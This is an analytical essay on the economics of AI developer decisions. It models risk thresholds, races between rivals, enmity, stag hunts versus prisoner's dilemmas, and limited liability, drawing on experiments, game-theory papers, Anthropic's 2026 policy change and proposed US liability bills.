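People might be more considerate than the model assumes. Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested this with 144 University of Bologna students in two-person teams, without mentioning the climate. Each team had a fixed ideal level of group production of 2, 6 or 10 units. The teams played ten rounds in pairs and then 15 rounds in groups of six, with two teams at each ideal level.

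Every team started each round with 150 tokens, and its payoff was

150 − 4 × (units it produced) − 10 × (distance between the group's total and the team's ideal)

Producing a unit cost a team 4 tokens but saved it 10 if the total was still below the team's ideal. The two teams whose ideal was 10 units therefore had a reason to keep producing until the total reached 10, and the other teams could not reduce it. The group would have earned the most with a total of 6.

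After the first five rounds, Abatayo and colleagues let teams in half of the sessions cancel units as well as produce them, at the same cost of 4 tokens each. The next table shows the results for groups of six. In the column for the best outcome, the two middle teams share the cost of producing 6 units.

| Result per round | Best outcome | Teams can only produce | Teams can also cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
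| Average group total | 6 | 9.8 | 5.97 |
| Group earnings, as a share of the best possible | 100% | 82% | 34% |
| Tokens for a team wanting 2 | 110 | 70 | 33 |
| Tokens for a team wanting 6 | 138 | 109 | 67 |
| Tokens for a team wanting 10 | 110 | 115 | 23 |

When teams could only produce, the total was almost exactly what the free-driver model predicts, and the teams that wanted 10 produced 86% of it. The group lost about 128 tokens a round compared with the best outcome, worth 64 cents at the experiment's exchange rate. Relative to that outcome, each of the keenest teams gained only 5 tokens, while each middle team lost 29 and each of the most reluctant lost 40. In pairs, the total was similarly close to the higher of the two teams' ideals, and the keener team produced about nine-tenths of it.

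When teams could cancel one another's work, the average total was almost exactly the best level of 6, but earnings collapsed. Teams wasted tokens undoing one another's work, and the total varied widely from round to round. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4% of rounds, at or below zero in about 23%, and at 15 or more in about 16%. Missing the target reduced the groups' earnings twice as much as the wasted effort did. The keenest teams' earnings fell most, from 115 tokens to 23, so a free driver that foresaw such a response would have good reason to compromise. These teams could not negotiate, because players could talk only to their own partner.

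The experiment is good evidence that people with different interests will free-drive when it is cheap and nobody can stop them. But the sums were small, and only six groups of six teams played under each set of rules. Outcomes were also certain, and no team could ruin itself. AI developers might be more cautious when their own survival is at stake. The experiment also assigned the teams their interests, so it can't show how much real developers' interests differ.

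### Where AI differs from geoengineering

McEvoy, McGinty and colleagues (2024), in *International Climate Agreements under the Threat of Solar Geoengineering*, note that "free" exaggerates how cheap even the particles are. It is a much worse description of training a frontier AI system. Suppose training costs c whether or not the system ends in catastrophe, and that G and L leave this cost out. The developer proceeds if (1 − p)G − pL is more than c, so its threshold becomes

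p* = (G − c) / (G + L)

With G = 40 and L = 100, the threshold is 28.6% if training is free and 14.3% if it costs 20. The cost of training can therefore stop a developer from taking a 15% risk.

That protection disappears once the developer has paid for training. Releasing a finished system or publishing its weights costs little, so the threshold for release goes back up to 28.6%. The developer would refuse to start a project with a known risk of 15%, but would release the system if it learned of that risk only after training. Geoengineering is a better analogy for release than for training, and the analogy is closest for published weights, which the developer cannot recall.

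Few companies can afford to train at the frontier, so it is less likely that one of them has an unusually high threshold. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes the number of actors in AI as large and growing, but it counts universities, states and companies that merely use AI as well as the laboratories that build the most advanced systems. Only the actors able to take the step in question affect the highest threshold. There may be three that can train the most capable model yet, and thousands that can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public.

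Other actors can also retaliate. Abatayo and colleagues mention military intervention as something that might restrain a free driver in geoengineering. An AI company depends on chips, electricity, customers and the law, so a government has milder ways to punish it. If the developer in the last example expected a penalty of 20 for proceeding, its threshold would fall to 14.3%, just as it did when training cost 20. The developer has to believe in the penalty before it proceeds, and outsiders may not know about a dangerous training run until it is over.

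Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks it very unlikely that a single city would start a geoengineering project against the wishes of the rest of the world, however cheap it was, because institutions and long negotiations usually stop such projects. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three. Regulation has grown since he wrote, but institutions still have no AI catastrophe to learn from.

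Those who want less of an activity can sometimes weaken the free driver's motive for it instead of opposing the activity directly. In the model by McEvoy and colleagues, a country wants less geoengineering when global emissions are lower. This gives countries that want less geoengineering an extra reason to cut their own emissions, and in some cases those cuts are enough to prevent it without any agreement. The closest parallel in AI would be a safer system that provided most of the benefits expected from the dangerous one, so that the keenest developer would gain less by proceeding.

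Finally, once the free driver has set the atmosphere's single level of cooling, other countries have nothing to add, whereas each AI developer can add to the danger. If three companies take separate steps, each with an independent 15% chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 39%. The highest threshold determines whether anyone goes first, but the final risk also depends on how many follow. Some cautious developers may follow anyway, because in Tan's model a catastrophe that harms every competitor equally does not affect the choice between leading and following.

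## When holding back means a rival goes first

The risk threshold G / (G + L) applies only if a developer can prevent the step by holding back. If a rival is about to take the same step, the developer will face the danger either way and can choose only whether it or the rival goes first.

Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American atomic bomb project, faced such a choice in 1942. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) recounts how he learned that a nuclear explosion might set off the hydrogen in the ocean and end human life. Germany had its own bomb project, so stopping might have meant losing the war. Compton first thought it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than take that risk. He later set a limit of about three chances in a million, and the project continued when the calculated risk came out slightly lower.

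AI developers and their supporters often say that if one developer doesn't build a dangerous system, another will. Whether this justifies going first depends on how likely the rival is to proceed, what the rival stands to gain, and whether one developer's restraint would make building the system any safer.

### Why the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan models two developers that can each deploy a system with a probability p of catastrophe. Whoever deploys first pays a cost, I. If all goes well, there is a prize, and here G stands for the whole of it. The follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. If catastrophe follows, each developer loses L, whichever of them caused it. The expected payoffs are

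Leading: (1 − p)(1 − S)G − pL − I

Following: (1 − p)SG − pL

The expected loss, pL, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. Leading is better when

G > I / ((1 − 2S)(1 − p))

Suppose I = 10, p = 0.2, S = 0.1 and L = 1,000. Leading then beats following whenever the prize is above 15.6. If the rival would never act, L would count in full, and proceeding would be worthwhile only if the prize were above (I + pL) / ((1 − S)(1 − p)), which is 292. When the prize is between 15.6 and 292, a developer proceeds even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

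With a prize of 100, for example, leading has an expected value of −138 and following −192, so the developer does better to lead, though both options are terrible. Its risk threshold also rises, from 7.3% without a rival to 87.5% when the alternative is to follow.

A worse catastrophe widens the range. If L rises to 10,000, a lone developer needs a prize of 2,792 to proceed, but a developer that expects its rival to act still needs only 15.6. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that does not strike first can hope to survive. The harm from a nuclear war then counts only against striking, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

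Tan also expects that a smaller AI disaster, a "warning shot", would not stop the race. In the formula, learning that a catastrophe would be worse does not change the required prize. The required prize does rise if the leader learns that a catastrophe is more likely, because the leader is then less likely to collect it, but doubling p from 20% to 40% raises it only from 15.6 to 20.8.

These results depend on the rival being certain to proceed. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. In a RAND model, by contrast, states choose whether to race at all.

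### How sure a developer must be about its rival

Few developers can be certain what a rival will do. Tan's model extends easily to cover this doubt. Let r be the probability that the rival proceeds if this developer holds back, and suppose that nobody gains or loses anything if neither proceeds. Leading is then better when

G > (I + (1 − r)pL) / ((1 − p)(1 − S − rS))

This is Tan's result when r = 1 and the condition for a developer with no rival when r = 0. In between, the part of the loss the developer could have prevented, (1 − r)pL, counts against leading.

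| Chance that the rival proceeds (r) | Prize needed to lead, L = 1,000 | Prize needed to lead, L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 99% | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| 90% | 46.3 | 324 |
| 50% | 162 | 1,485 |
| 0% | 292 | 2,792 |

The size of the catastrophe matters again if there is any doubt that the rival will proceed. With a prize of 100, a developer that would lose 1,000 should lead only if it thinks the rival is more than 72% likely to proceed. If it would lose 10,000, it needs to be more than 97% sure. People who fear extinction most therefore need the strongest evidence that a rival will proceed before they can use that as a reason to go ahead.

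Evidence that a rival would proceed is easier to find when there are several rivals, because any one of them is enough. If three rivals each have an independent 50% chance of proceeding, the chance that at least one does is 87.5%. But beliefs about rivals can go out of date. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) cites Daniel Ellsberg's account that the American bomb project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

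A rival that is certain to deploy may still take longer to do so. In Tan's model, the probability of catastrophe falls as safety research continues (p = e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on research and λ is the rate of learning). If four years of research bring the risk down to 20%, a fifth year would bring it down to 13.4%. If a developer could deploy after four years and its rival only after five, holding back would reduce the developer's expected loss by 66, and the prize it needs to justify going first would rise from 15.6 to about 120. This assumes that the rival uses the extra year to make its system safer. A developer that thinks its rival is careless has an incentive to go first.

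The loss also does not cancel out if each system brings its own danger. Tan's race ends with the first deployment. But if every system carried an independent 20% chance of catastrophe, a developer whose rival had already deployed would raise the overall chance by 16 percentage points by deploying too. With L = 1,000, staying out would avoid an expected loss of 160.

### When the rival has less to gain

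Tan gives both developers the same prize and the same loss, and leaves unequal losses to future work. The model's logic can be extended to developers with unequal stakes.

A large potential loss makes a lone developer cautious, but it makes no difference to a developer that is sure its rival will proceed. The developer's own loss, L, appears in both of its payoffs, so it cancels whatever its size. A developer that would lose 10 and one that would lose 10,000 both prefer leading to following once their prize is above 15.6.

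Unequal prizes matter because they determine whether there is a credible rival. Suppose the larger developer's prize is 100 and the smaller one's is 12. The smaller developer would rather follow than lead, and it would not proceed alone. The larger developer can therefore prevent the step by holding back, and it does so because it would need a prize of 292 to proceed. If the smaller developer's prize rose to 20, each would prefer leading to following, and either could proceed for fear that the other would go first, even though neither wants the step taken.

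The larger developer needs some reason to fear that its rival will go first, since both would be better off if both waited. A growing prize can provide one. The larger developer will proceed whatever anyone else does once its prize reaches 292. The smaller developer can foresee this and would rather go slightly earlier than follow. The larger developer can foresee that and would go earlier still. The date keeps getting earlier until it reaches the point where the smaller developer's prize is only 15.6 and the smaller developer no longer wants to lead. The larger developer proceeds then, just in time to prevent its rival from going first.

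| Smaller developer's prize, as a share of the larger one's | Larger developer's prize when it proceeds |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15.6 |
| 50% | 31.3 |
| 20% | 78.1 |
| 10% | 156 |
| 5% or less | 292 |

The developer with the most to gain goes first, but its weaker rival determines when. The developer can ignore this rival only if the rival's prize is less than about a twentieth of its own. The table holds the risk at 20% throughout and leaves out any benefit from waiting for more information.

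Economists have found the same pattern in ordinary investment, where there is no risk of catastrophe. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) study firms choosing when to adopt a new technology. With two firms, each tries to adopt before the other until going first is worth no more than going second. But if preemption gains them little, both firms can adopt late, which is the best symmetric outcome for them.

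In *Real Options in an Asymmetric Duopoly*, Pawlina and Kort (2004) model two firms, one of which faces higher investment costs. If the cost difference is moderate and investing first brings a large advantage, the low-cost firm invests at the moment when the high-cost firm would become willing to invest first. If the cost difference is large enough, the high-cost firm is no longer a threat, and the low-cost firm times its investment as a monopolist would.

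The cut-off depends on the advantage of going first. Suppose a firm gains twice as much from being the only investor, rather than being left behind, as it does from catching up later. For a middling combination of interest rates, growth and uncertainty (β = 2 in the formula), the weaker firm stops being a threat once its costs are 50% higher than its rival's. If being the only investor is worth three times as much as catching up, the weaker firm's costs must be twice its rival's.

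Pawlina and Kort also find that a weaker firm can benefit when its own costs rise. The stronger firm is then under less pressure to invest and does so later, so the weaker one keeps its existing profits for longer. A lagging AI developer might similarly gain by convincing the leader that it will not go first, especially if the leader would use the time to reduce a danger they share. This is an inference from their model, in which firms do not risk destroying each other.

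Monitoring could provide the same reassurance. Tan finds that a leader can ignore its rival and judge the step on its merits if it can see that the rival is far from ready. But when the rival is nearly ready, the same information could make either of them rush.

### Why rivals end up equally reckless

In Tan's model, developers choose only whether to deploy, while in Polborn's they choose how many restrictions to place on a technology. Fewer restrictions make it more powerful and more dangerous. Catastrophe follows if any player passes a tipping point whose location nobody knows, so the total risk depends only on the player with the fewest restrictions.

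If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize. A player that chooses recklessness x wins with probability x^α divided by the sum of every player's x^α. The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is. If one of two players is 10% more reckless than the other, it wins 57% of the time when α = 3 and 95% of the time when α = 30.

The most reckless player sets the risk for everyone, so the others can match its recklessness without adding to the danger. Doing so improves their chances of winning, so all players choose the same level. Tan's cancellation applies here too, but only to players who are catching up. A player that takes more risk than the others increases the danger for everyone, including itself, so the size of the catastrophe can still deter it.

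The group can stay at a given level only if nobody wants to go further, and the player who values winning most is the first to want to. Let g be that player's valuation of winning, measured against the loss from a catastrophe, so that g = G/L. If the risk rises in proportion to recklessness, the lowest risk that two players can sustain is

p = αg / (αg + 2g + 4)

When α = 3, the risk is 6.7% if both players have a valuation of g = 0.1, and 23% if both have g = 0.5. The risk is also 23% if one player has g = 0.1 and the other has g = 0.5. The more cautious player would accept a risk of at most 9.1% if it were deciding alone, but it matches its rival because holding back would lose it the contest without making anyone safer.

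A decisive contest can be extremely dangerous even if neither player cares much about winning. If α = 30 and both players value winning at 0.1, the risk is 42% and each player's expected payoff is −0.39, compared with +0.05 if both had stayed at a completely safe level.

A single developer would stay at that safe level, because it wins the prize without risk. One rival is enough to create the danger, but further rivals reduce it, as long as the developer keenest to win does not value winning more than survival. Polborn argues that with many rivals, a little extra recklessness is less likely to win the contest, but the harm to the developer itself is just as great, however many others die too.

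| Number of rivals | α = 3, g = 0.1 | α = 3, g = 0.5 | α = 30, g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 23.1% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 22.2% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 18.1% | 38.0% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 13.3% | 34.4% |

The table shows the lowest risk at which no player gains by becoming more reckless, whether by a little or a lot. Polborn's formula accounts only for small increases in recklessness and gives lower figures for large groups, such as 21% instead of 34% in the bottom right-hand corner. The risk still falls as rivals are added, but more slowly than the formula implies. Adding rivals lowers the risk only if no newcomer has a higher valuation than the existing players, because one who did would set a new level for all of them.

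These figures describe the best case, but it is also always an equilibrium for every player to remove all restrictions. If everyone else has done so, the risk is already at its maximum, and a player that restores its own restrictions only makes itself more likely to lose. Polborn gives two reasons to hope for a safer outcome. Players might settle on the safest sustainable level because it is best for all of them, and if they move one after another, only that level remains an equilibrium. These reasons offer little reassurance if developers move at the same time and distrust one another.

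The model also assumes that removing restrictions costs nothing. If keeping up required heavy investment, a player that cared much less about winning might stay behind, though the player that cared most would still determine the level of risk.

### Rivals who hate to lose

A developer may want to win for its own sake or because it cannot bear a rival winning. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call the second motive enmity. It is a form of relative gains, meaning gains valued for the advantage they give over a rival.

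In this model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. A team does not care who succeeds if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

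The next table applies their formulas with μ = 1.

| Enmity (e) | 2 teams, capabilities unknown | 2 teams, capabilities known to all | 5 teams, capabilities unknown | 5 teams, capabilities known to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% | 20% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 60% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% | 83% |

Enmity always increases the risk, since teams give up safety just to stop someone else from winning. Information can increase it too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing must weigh a small improvement in its chances against the added danger. But Emery and colleagues find that when luck plays a larger part in who wins, sharing information about capabilities is often safer than letting each team know only its own, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

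In this model, unlike Tan's, a larger catastrophe makes teams more careful. Suppose a developer would gain 90 by winning and 10 if its rival won, and would lose L in a disaster. On the model's scale, its enmity is then e = 80 / (90 + L). If L = 100, enmity is 0.42, and five teams with unknown capabilities run a 52.5% risk of disaster. If L = 1,000, enmity is 0.07 and they take no risk. The loss does not cancel out because each team controls the safety of the system it would build, whereas Tan's developers face the same danger whoever leads.

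*Racing to the Precipice* also finds that adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, the opposite of Polborn's result. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so a team that cuts corners adds to the danger only if it wins. With five equal teams, that happens a fifth of the time. In Polborn's model, a reckless player endangers everyone, including itself, even if it loses, so it bears the full risk of its choice however many rivals it has. Extra developers are therefore more worrying if the danger comes from the winning system than if it comes from whichever system is most reckless. The exception in Armstrong and colleagues' model is that adding teams makes a disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking.

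In the model, every team has the same level of enmity. Real developers may differ in this, and one that especially dreads a rival's success has a private stake in going first, even if it expects little profit.

### When both can hold back

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches this result by assuming that each state maximises its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety slows capability growth, so each state cuts it to the minimum. The result depends mostly on this assumption, because it leaves catastrophe out of the states' objectives.

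*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on an online forum, adds the risk of catastrophe back to the payoffs. If neither side builds, each gets nothing, so building alone is better than joint restraint only when the danger is below the original risk threshold, G / (G + L). Above that threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both wait for it, but either can give up and catch a rabbit alone, so each should do whatever the other does.

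Tan's figures fit this description. With a prize of 100 and L = 1,000, a developer that broke a joint pause would lower its expected value from 0 to −138, so it has no reason to break the pause unless it expects its rival to do so. Tan's result does not include mutual restraint because the model starts after the race has begun, when a developer can only lead or follow. If the prize is growing towards 292, however, a pause that is stable today can collapse because each developer expects the other to break it later.

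When developers have unequal stakes, mutual restraint lasts only if the agreed risk is above the highest threshold in the group. If the three developers with thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20% face a 15% risk, the third proceeds whatever the others do. The lower thresholds of the other two then no longer protect anyone, and those developers have to choose between leading and following.

The writer Hunter Ash, quoted in the post, argues that AI lacks the deterrent that nuclear weapons provide, because once a rival has secretly built a safe superintelligence, it is too late to retaliate. Ash therefore thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The post's counterargument is that if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a joint pause is stable at any risk above 10%, however bad losing the race would be.

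This answers the claim that restraint is impossible, but Ash's worry still affects how much trust restraint requires. In the earlier example, a developer with a prize of 100 would hold back as long as its rival was less than 72% likely to proceed. If a successful rival would also dominate the developer, causing it a further loss of 100, the developer would hold back only if its rival was less than 51% likely to proceed. The post describes verification and assurance as the hard part.

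Roussel and colleagues find a mixture of these outcomes in their model of two states. They measure the cost of losing control, C, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe but improves a state's chance of winning. For two equally capable states in a winner-take-all race with little technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1), their formulas give three ranges:

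| Cost of losing control (C) | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

When C is above 8.9, a state prefers to pause even if its rival races, which cannot happen in Tan's model. Pausing reduces the danger even though the rival keeps racing, because the pausing state still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, it does so safely.

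A gap between the states makes a joint pause harder to sustain. If the stronger state would win 80% of the time when both pause, the weaker state will keep to the pause only if C is above 3.1, rather than 1.6. The weaker state would probably lose a careful race, so it has less to lose by gambling, and its choice again determines whether the stronger state can safely wait.

Waiting can also let a developer learn from a rival's deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms whose systems may share the same flaw. If one firm deploys and its system proves unsafe, it can withdraw the system, and the other firm learns from the failure. When the probability of a flaw is low, the firms may rush to deploy because the first gets a larger share of the market. When it is higher, each may wait for the other to try first, and when it is higher still, neither deploys.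 The model fits failures that companies can survive and correct, but not a catastrophe that leaves no one to learn from it.

### How people and companies respond to rivals

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They paired 338 participants, who chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The safe choice moved a player forward one step, while the unsafe choice moved them one and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback at the end, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

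The researchers expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either. The opponent's previous choice mattered much more. In the fullest analyses, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

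These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had found nothing, so they need confirmation. The setback also fell only on the player who had taken the risk, so a player who stayed safe avoided the danger. Tan's cancellation therefore cannot explain why people copied their rivals. The experiment suggests that competition can make people reckless even when restraint would protect them.

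Anthropic used the same reasoning when it revised its safety policy. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. In its new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company warned that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

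Anthropic argues that rivals would proceed anyway. It also assumes that they would be less careful, and that a company that fell behind could no longer do useful safety research. Each of these two assumptions would make leading more attractive than it is in Tan's basic model. But a company that reasons this way gives its rivals more reason to expect it to proceed, and they can then use the same argument. Maximal recklessness sustains itself this way in Polborn's model.

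Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". That objection does not rule out a joint commitment. If the race is a stag hunt, a company that refuses to stop alone would still keep a promise to stop with the others, provided it could check that they had stopped too. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the company would break that promise as soon as it could do so without being punished.

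## Unequal shares of the harm

So far, each developer's loss, L, has been just a number. In practice, a company usually loses far less in a disaster than the rest of society does, and the gap varies by developer.

A developer with assets of 50 might consider a step that would gain it 20 if it succeeded and do harm worth 1,000 if it went wrong. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, its threshold would be 20/1,020, or about 2%. But it can't pay more than the 50 it has, so its threshold is 20/70, or about 29%.

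| Developer's assets | Risk threshold (harm of 1,000, G = 20) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7% |
| 50 | 28.6% |
| 200 | 9.1% |
| 1,000 or more | 2.0% |

When all four developers agree that the risk is 15%, the two poorer ones proceed and the two richer ones refrain, although all four would gain the same amount and do the same harm. Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, stops victims from collecting from them the damages that a developer cannot pay.

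### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people and companies "judgment proof" if they cannot pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects their behaviour. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company itself can lose at most $100 million.

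The company decides whether to build the plant and how carefully to run it, and the legal rule affects these two decisions differently. Under strict liability, the company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

Suppose the developer with assets of 50 could spend 4 on a safety measure that cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%. The measure would reduce the expected harm by 50, far more than it costs. Under strict liability, however, it would reduce the developer's expected payment only from 5 to 2.5, so the developer would not buy it. If a negligence rule required the measure, the developer would buy it, because spending 4 would remove an expected liability of 5. Shavell shows more generally that a negligence rule can secure proper care from companies too poor for strict liability to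 do so.

A negligence rule influences the decision to proceed much less. Once the developer has bought the safety measure, it owes nothing for harm from the remaining 5% risk, so the law adds nothing to L. Strict liability would at least put the developer's 50 at stake. This difference matters for frontier AI if some danger remains however carefully a developer works.

### Insurance, missing claims and rescue

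Insurance could in principle close the gap. If the developer had to insure the full 1,000 at a fair price, it would pay a premium of 150 to take a 15% risk for a gain of 20. Its threshold would return to 2%, even though its assets are only 50.

Companies with few assets have little reason to buy this cover voluntarily, so those least able to pay for a disaster are also the least likely to insure against it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium covering the $70,000 they could not have paid themselves.

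A government could make insurance compulsory, but the effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover. If the insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its operators, the company may spend less on training than it would with its own $200 million at risk. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) makes the same point and adds that minimum asset requirements can keep out companies that should be allowed to operate.

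AI looks hard to insure. An insurer would have to judge precautions inside the developer's offices and data centres, and to price a catastrophe that has never produced a claim. A large enough disaster would also leave the insurer, like the developer, unable to pay the damages.

A developer may also escape paying because its victims do not sue or do not win. They may be unable to prove which system harmed them, they may live in another country, or each may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. People not yet born cannot sue. If the developer with assets of 200 expected successful claims for only a tenth of the harm, its L would fall to 100 and its threshold would rise from 9.1% to 16.7%.

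The hope of a government rescue has a similar effect. Suppose the government would give the developer with assets of 50 a grant of 30 after a disaster, because hospitals or the armed forces relied on its systems. The developer's L would then be 20 and its threshold 50%. A government is more likely to rescue a company that others cannot do without, so a large developer may be better protected than its assets suggest.

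### Evidence from industrial pollution

Polluting companies offer a test of whether weaker liability changes behaviour. Under the American Superfund law of 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency can make companies pay to clean up toxic sites, and a public fund pays when they cannot. *The Limits of Limited Liability*, a working paper by Akey and Appel (2020), mentions claims of $4.8 billion, $3.6 billion and $2.1 billion against three companies. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the agency recovered only a fraction of each claim.

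Many polluting plants belong to subsidiaries of larger companies. Before 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for pollution if its subsidiary could not. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others did so only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that parents were liable only if they had abused the corporate form or operated the polluting site themselves.

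The ruling gave new protection to parent companies in the regions with the broader tests and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021) compared plants in the two sets of regions before and after the ruling. Their data cover 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with plants divided almost equally between the two groups. They also compared plants with the same parent and plants using the same chemicals, which helps to rule out other explanations.

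| Outcome at plants whose parents gained protection | Change relative to the other plants |
|---|---|
| Toxic pollution of the ground | Up 5–9% over five years |
| Changes to production processes that reduce pollution | Down 15–17% |
| Better operating practices, such as record keeping | No clear change |
| Output and employment | No clear change |

The extra pollution came mainly from financially weaker subsidiaries, where the parent's protection was most likely to matter. Investors seem to have understood what parents stood to gain, since shares in the most exposed parents rose about 1% around the court hearing.

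These results support Shavell's prediction that companies take less care when they would bear less of the harm. They do not show that companies also do more of the dangerous activity, because output did not change. Akey and Appel suggest that cleanup and pollution control are often fixed costs, which do not affect how much a plant produces.

An effect of 5–9% is modest, but the ruling removed only one layer of liability. Subsidiaries still had their own assets to lose, and other rules on toxic waste still applied. Pollution is also a routine harm that companies can measure and gradually reduce. The study is good evidence that liability affects companies' behaviour, but it cannot show how much liability would change a developer's threshold for proceeding despite the risk of a rare catastrophe.

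### Would leaders be careful because they would die too?

Limited liability protects people's money, but it would not save even the richest founder from an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. This may seem to imply that the people who run AI companies must be careful.

This is partly right. Suppose a chief executive counts success as a gain of 20, the company's ruin as a loss of 50 and their own death as a loss of 500. The threshold for proceeding then depends on how many of the possible catastrophes would kill the executive.

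| Share of catastrophes that would kill everyone | Executive's average loss | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 28.6% |
| 10% | 95 | 17.4% |
| 50% | 275 | 6.8% |
| All | 500 | 3.8% |

Fear of death makes this executive much more cautious when extinction is the main danger. But if fewer than about one in seven catastrophes would kill everyone, the executive would still accept a 15% risk. A power grid failure or a financial collapse could do enormous harm while leaving the company's leaders alive and rich.

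Developers' exposure differs most in these survivable disasters. One company may have few assets, while another has profitable businesses that lawsuits could destroy. A third may be in a country where foreign victims are unlikely to collect damages.

Even if failure were certain to kill the executive, the executive would not weigh the risk as society would. Suppose everyone on Earth values their life at 500, but an ordinary person would gain only 2 from success, while the executive would gain 20. The ordinary person would accept a risk of up to 0.4%, and the executive would accept up to 3.8%. The executive would take almost ten times the risk because the reward is ten times as large.

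People also value survival differently, depending on their age, their hopes of a longer life and whether they have children. In the case of extinction, these differences make the stakes unequal, rather than differences in wealth and legal protection.

Competition weakens the argument further. In Tan's model, the fear of death gives a developer no reason to wait if its rival is certain to proceed, and it becomes a reason to go first if the rival seems less careful.

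The company heads who signed the 2023 statement on extinction kept building AI, which shows that even sincere concern about extinction need not stop a developer. It does not prove that they cared little about dying, since they may have thought that each step carried little risk or that others would take it anyway. The argument is strongest for a developer that has no rival and is considering a step whose main danger is extinction.

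### What developers owe in late 2026

For survivable disasters, L depends heavily on the law. US states have sued OpenAI, and lawsuits can make a company more careful if it expects to survive and pay. Several proposals would make it easier to sue developers, and at least one would make it harder.

The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). For example, a developer could owe a hospital damages if its AI agent broke into the hospital's computers while carrying out another task. This would raise L for accidents. However, most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and making a developer liable does not ensure that it can pay.

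The draft's other powers depend less on a developer's wealth. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. A regulator could use both before anyone was hurt. Shavell's analysis supports direct regulation of this kind where companies could not pay for the harm. In that analysis, however, a company that follows the rules still does not pay for the danger that remains, so it may take on too much risky work.

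Two other proposals would help victims who would otherwise struggle to win in court. In October, Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was negligent or the model defective.

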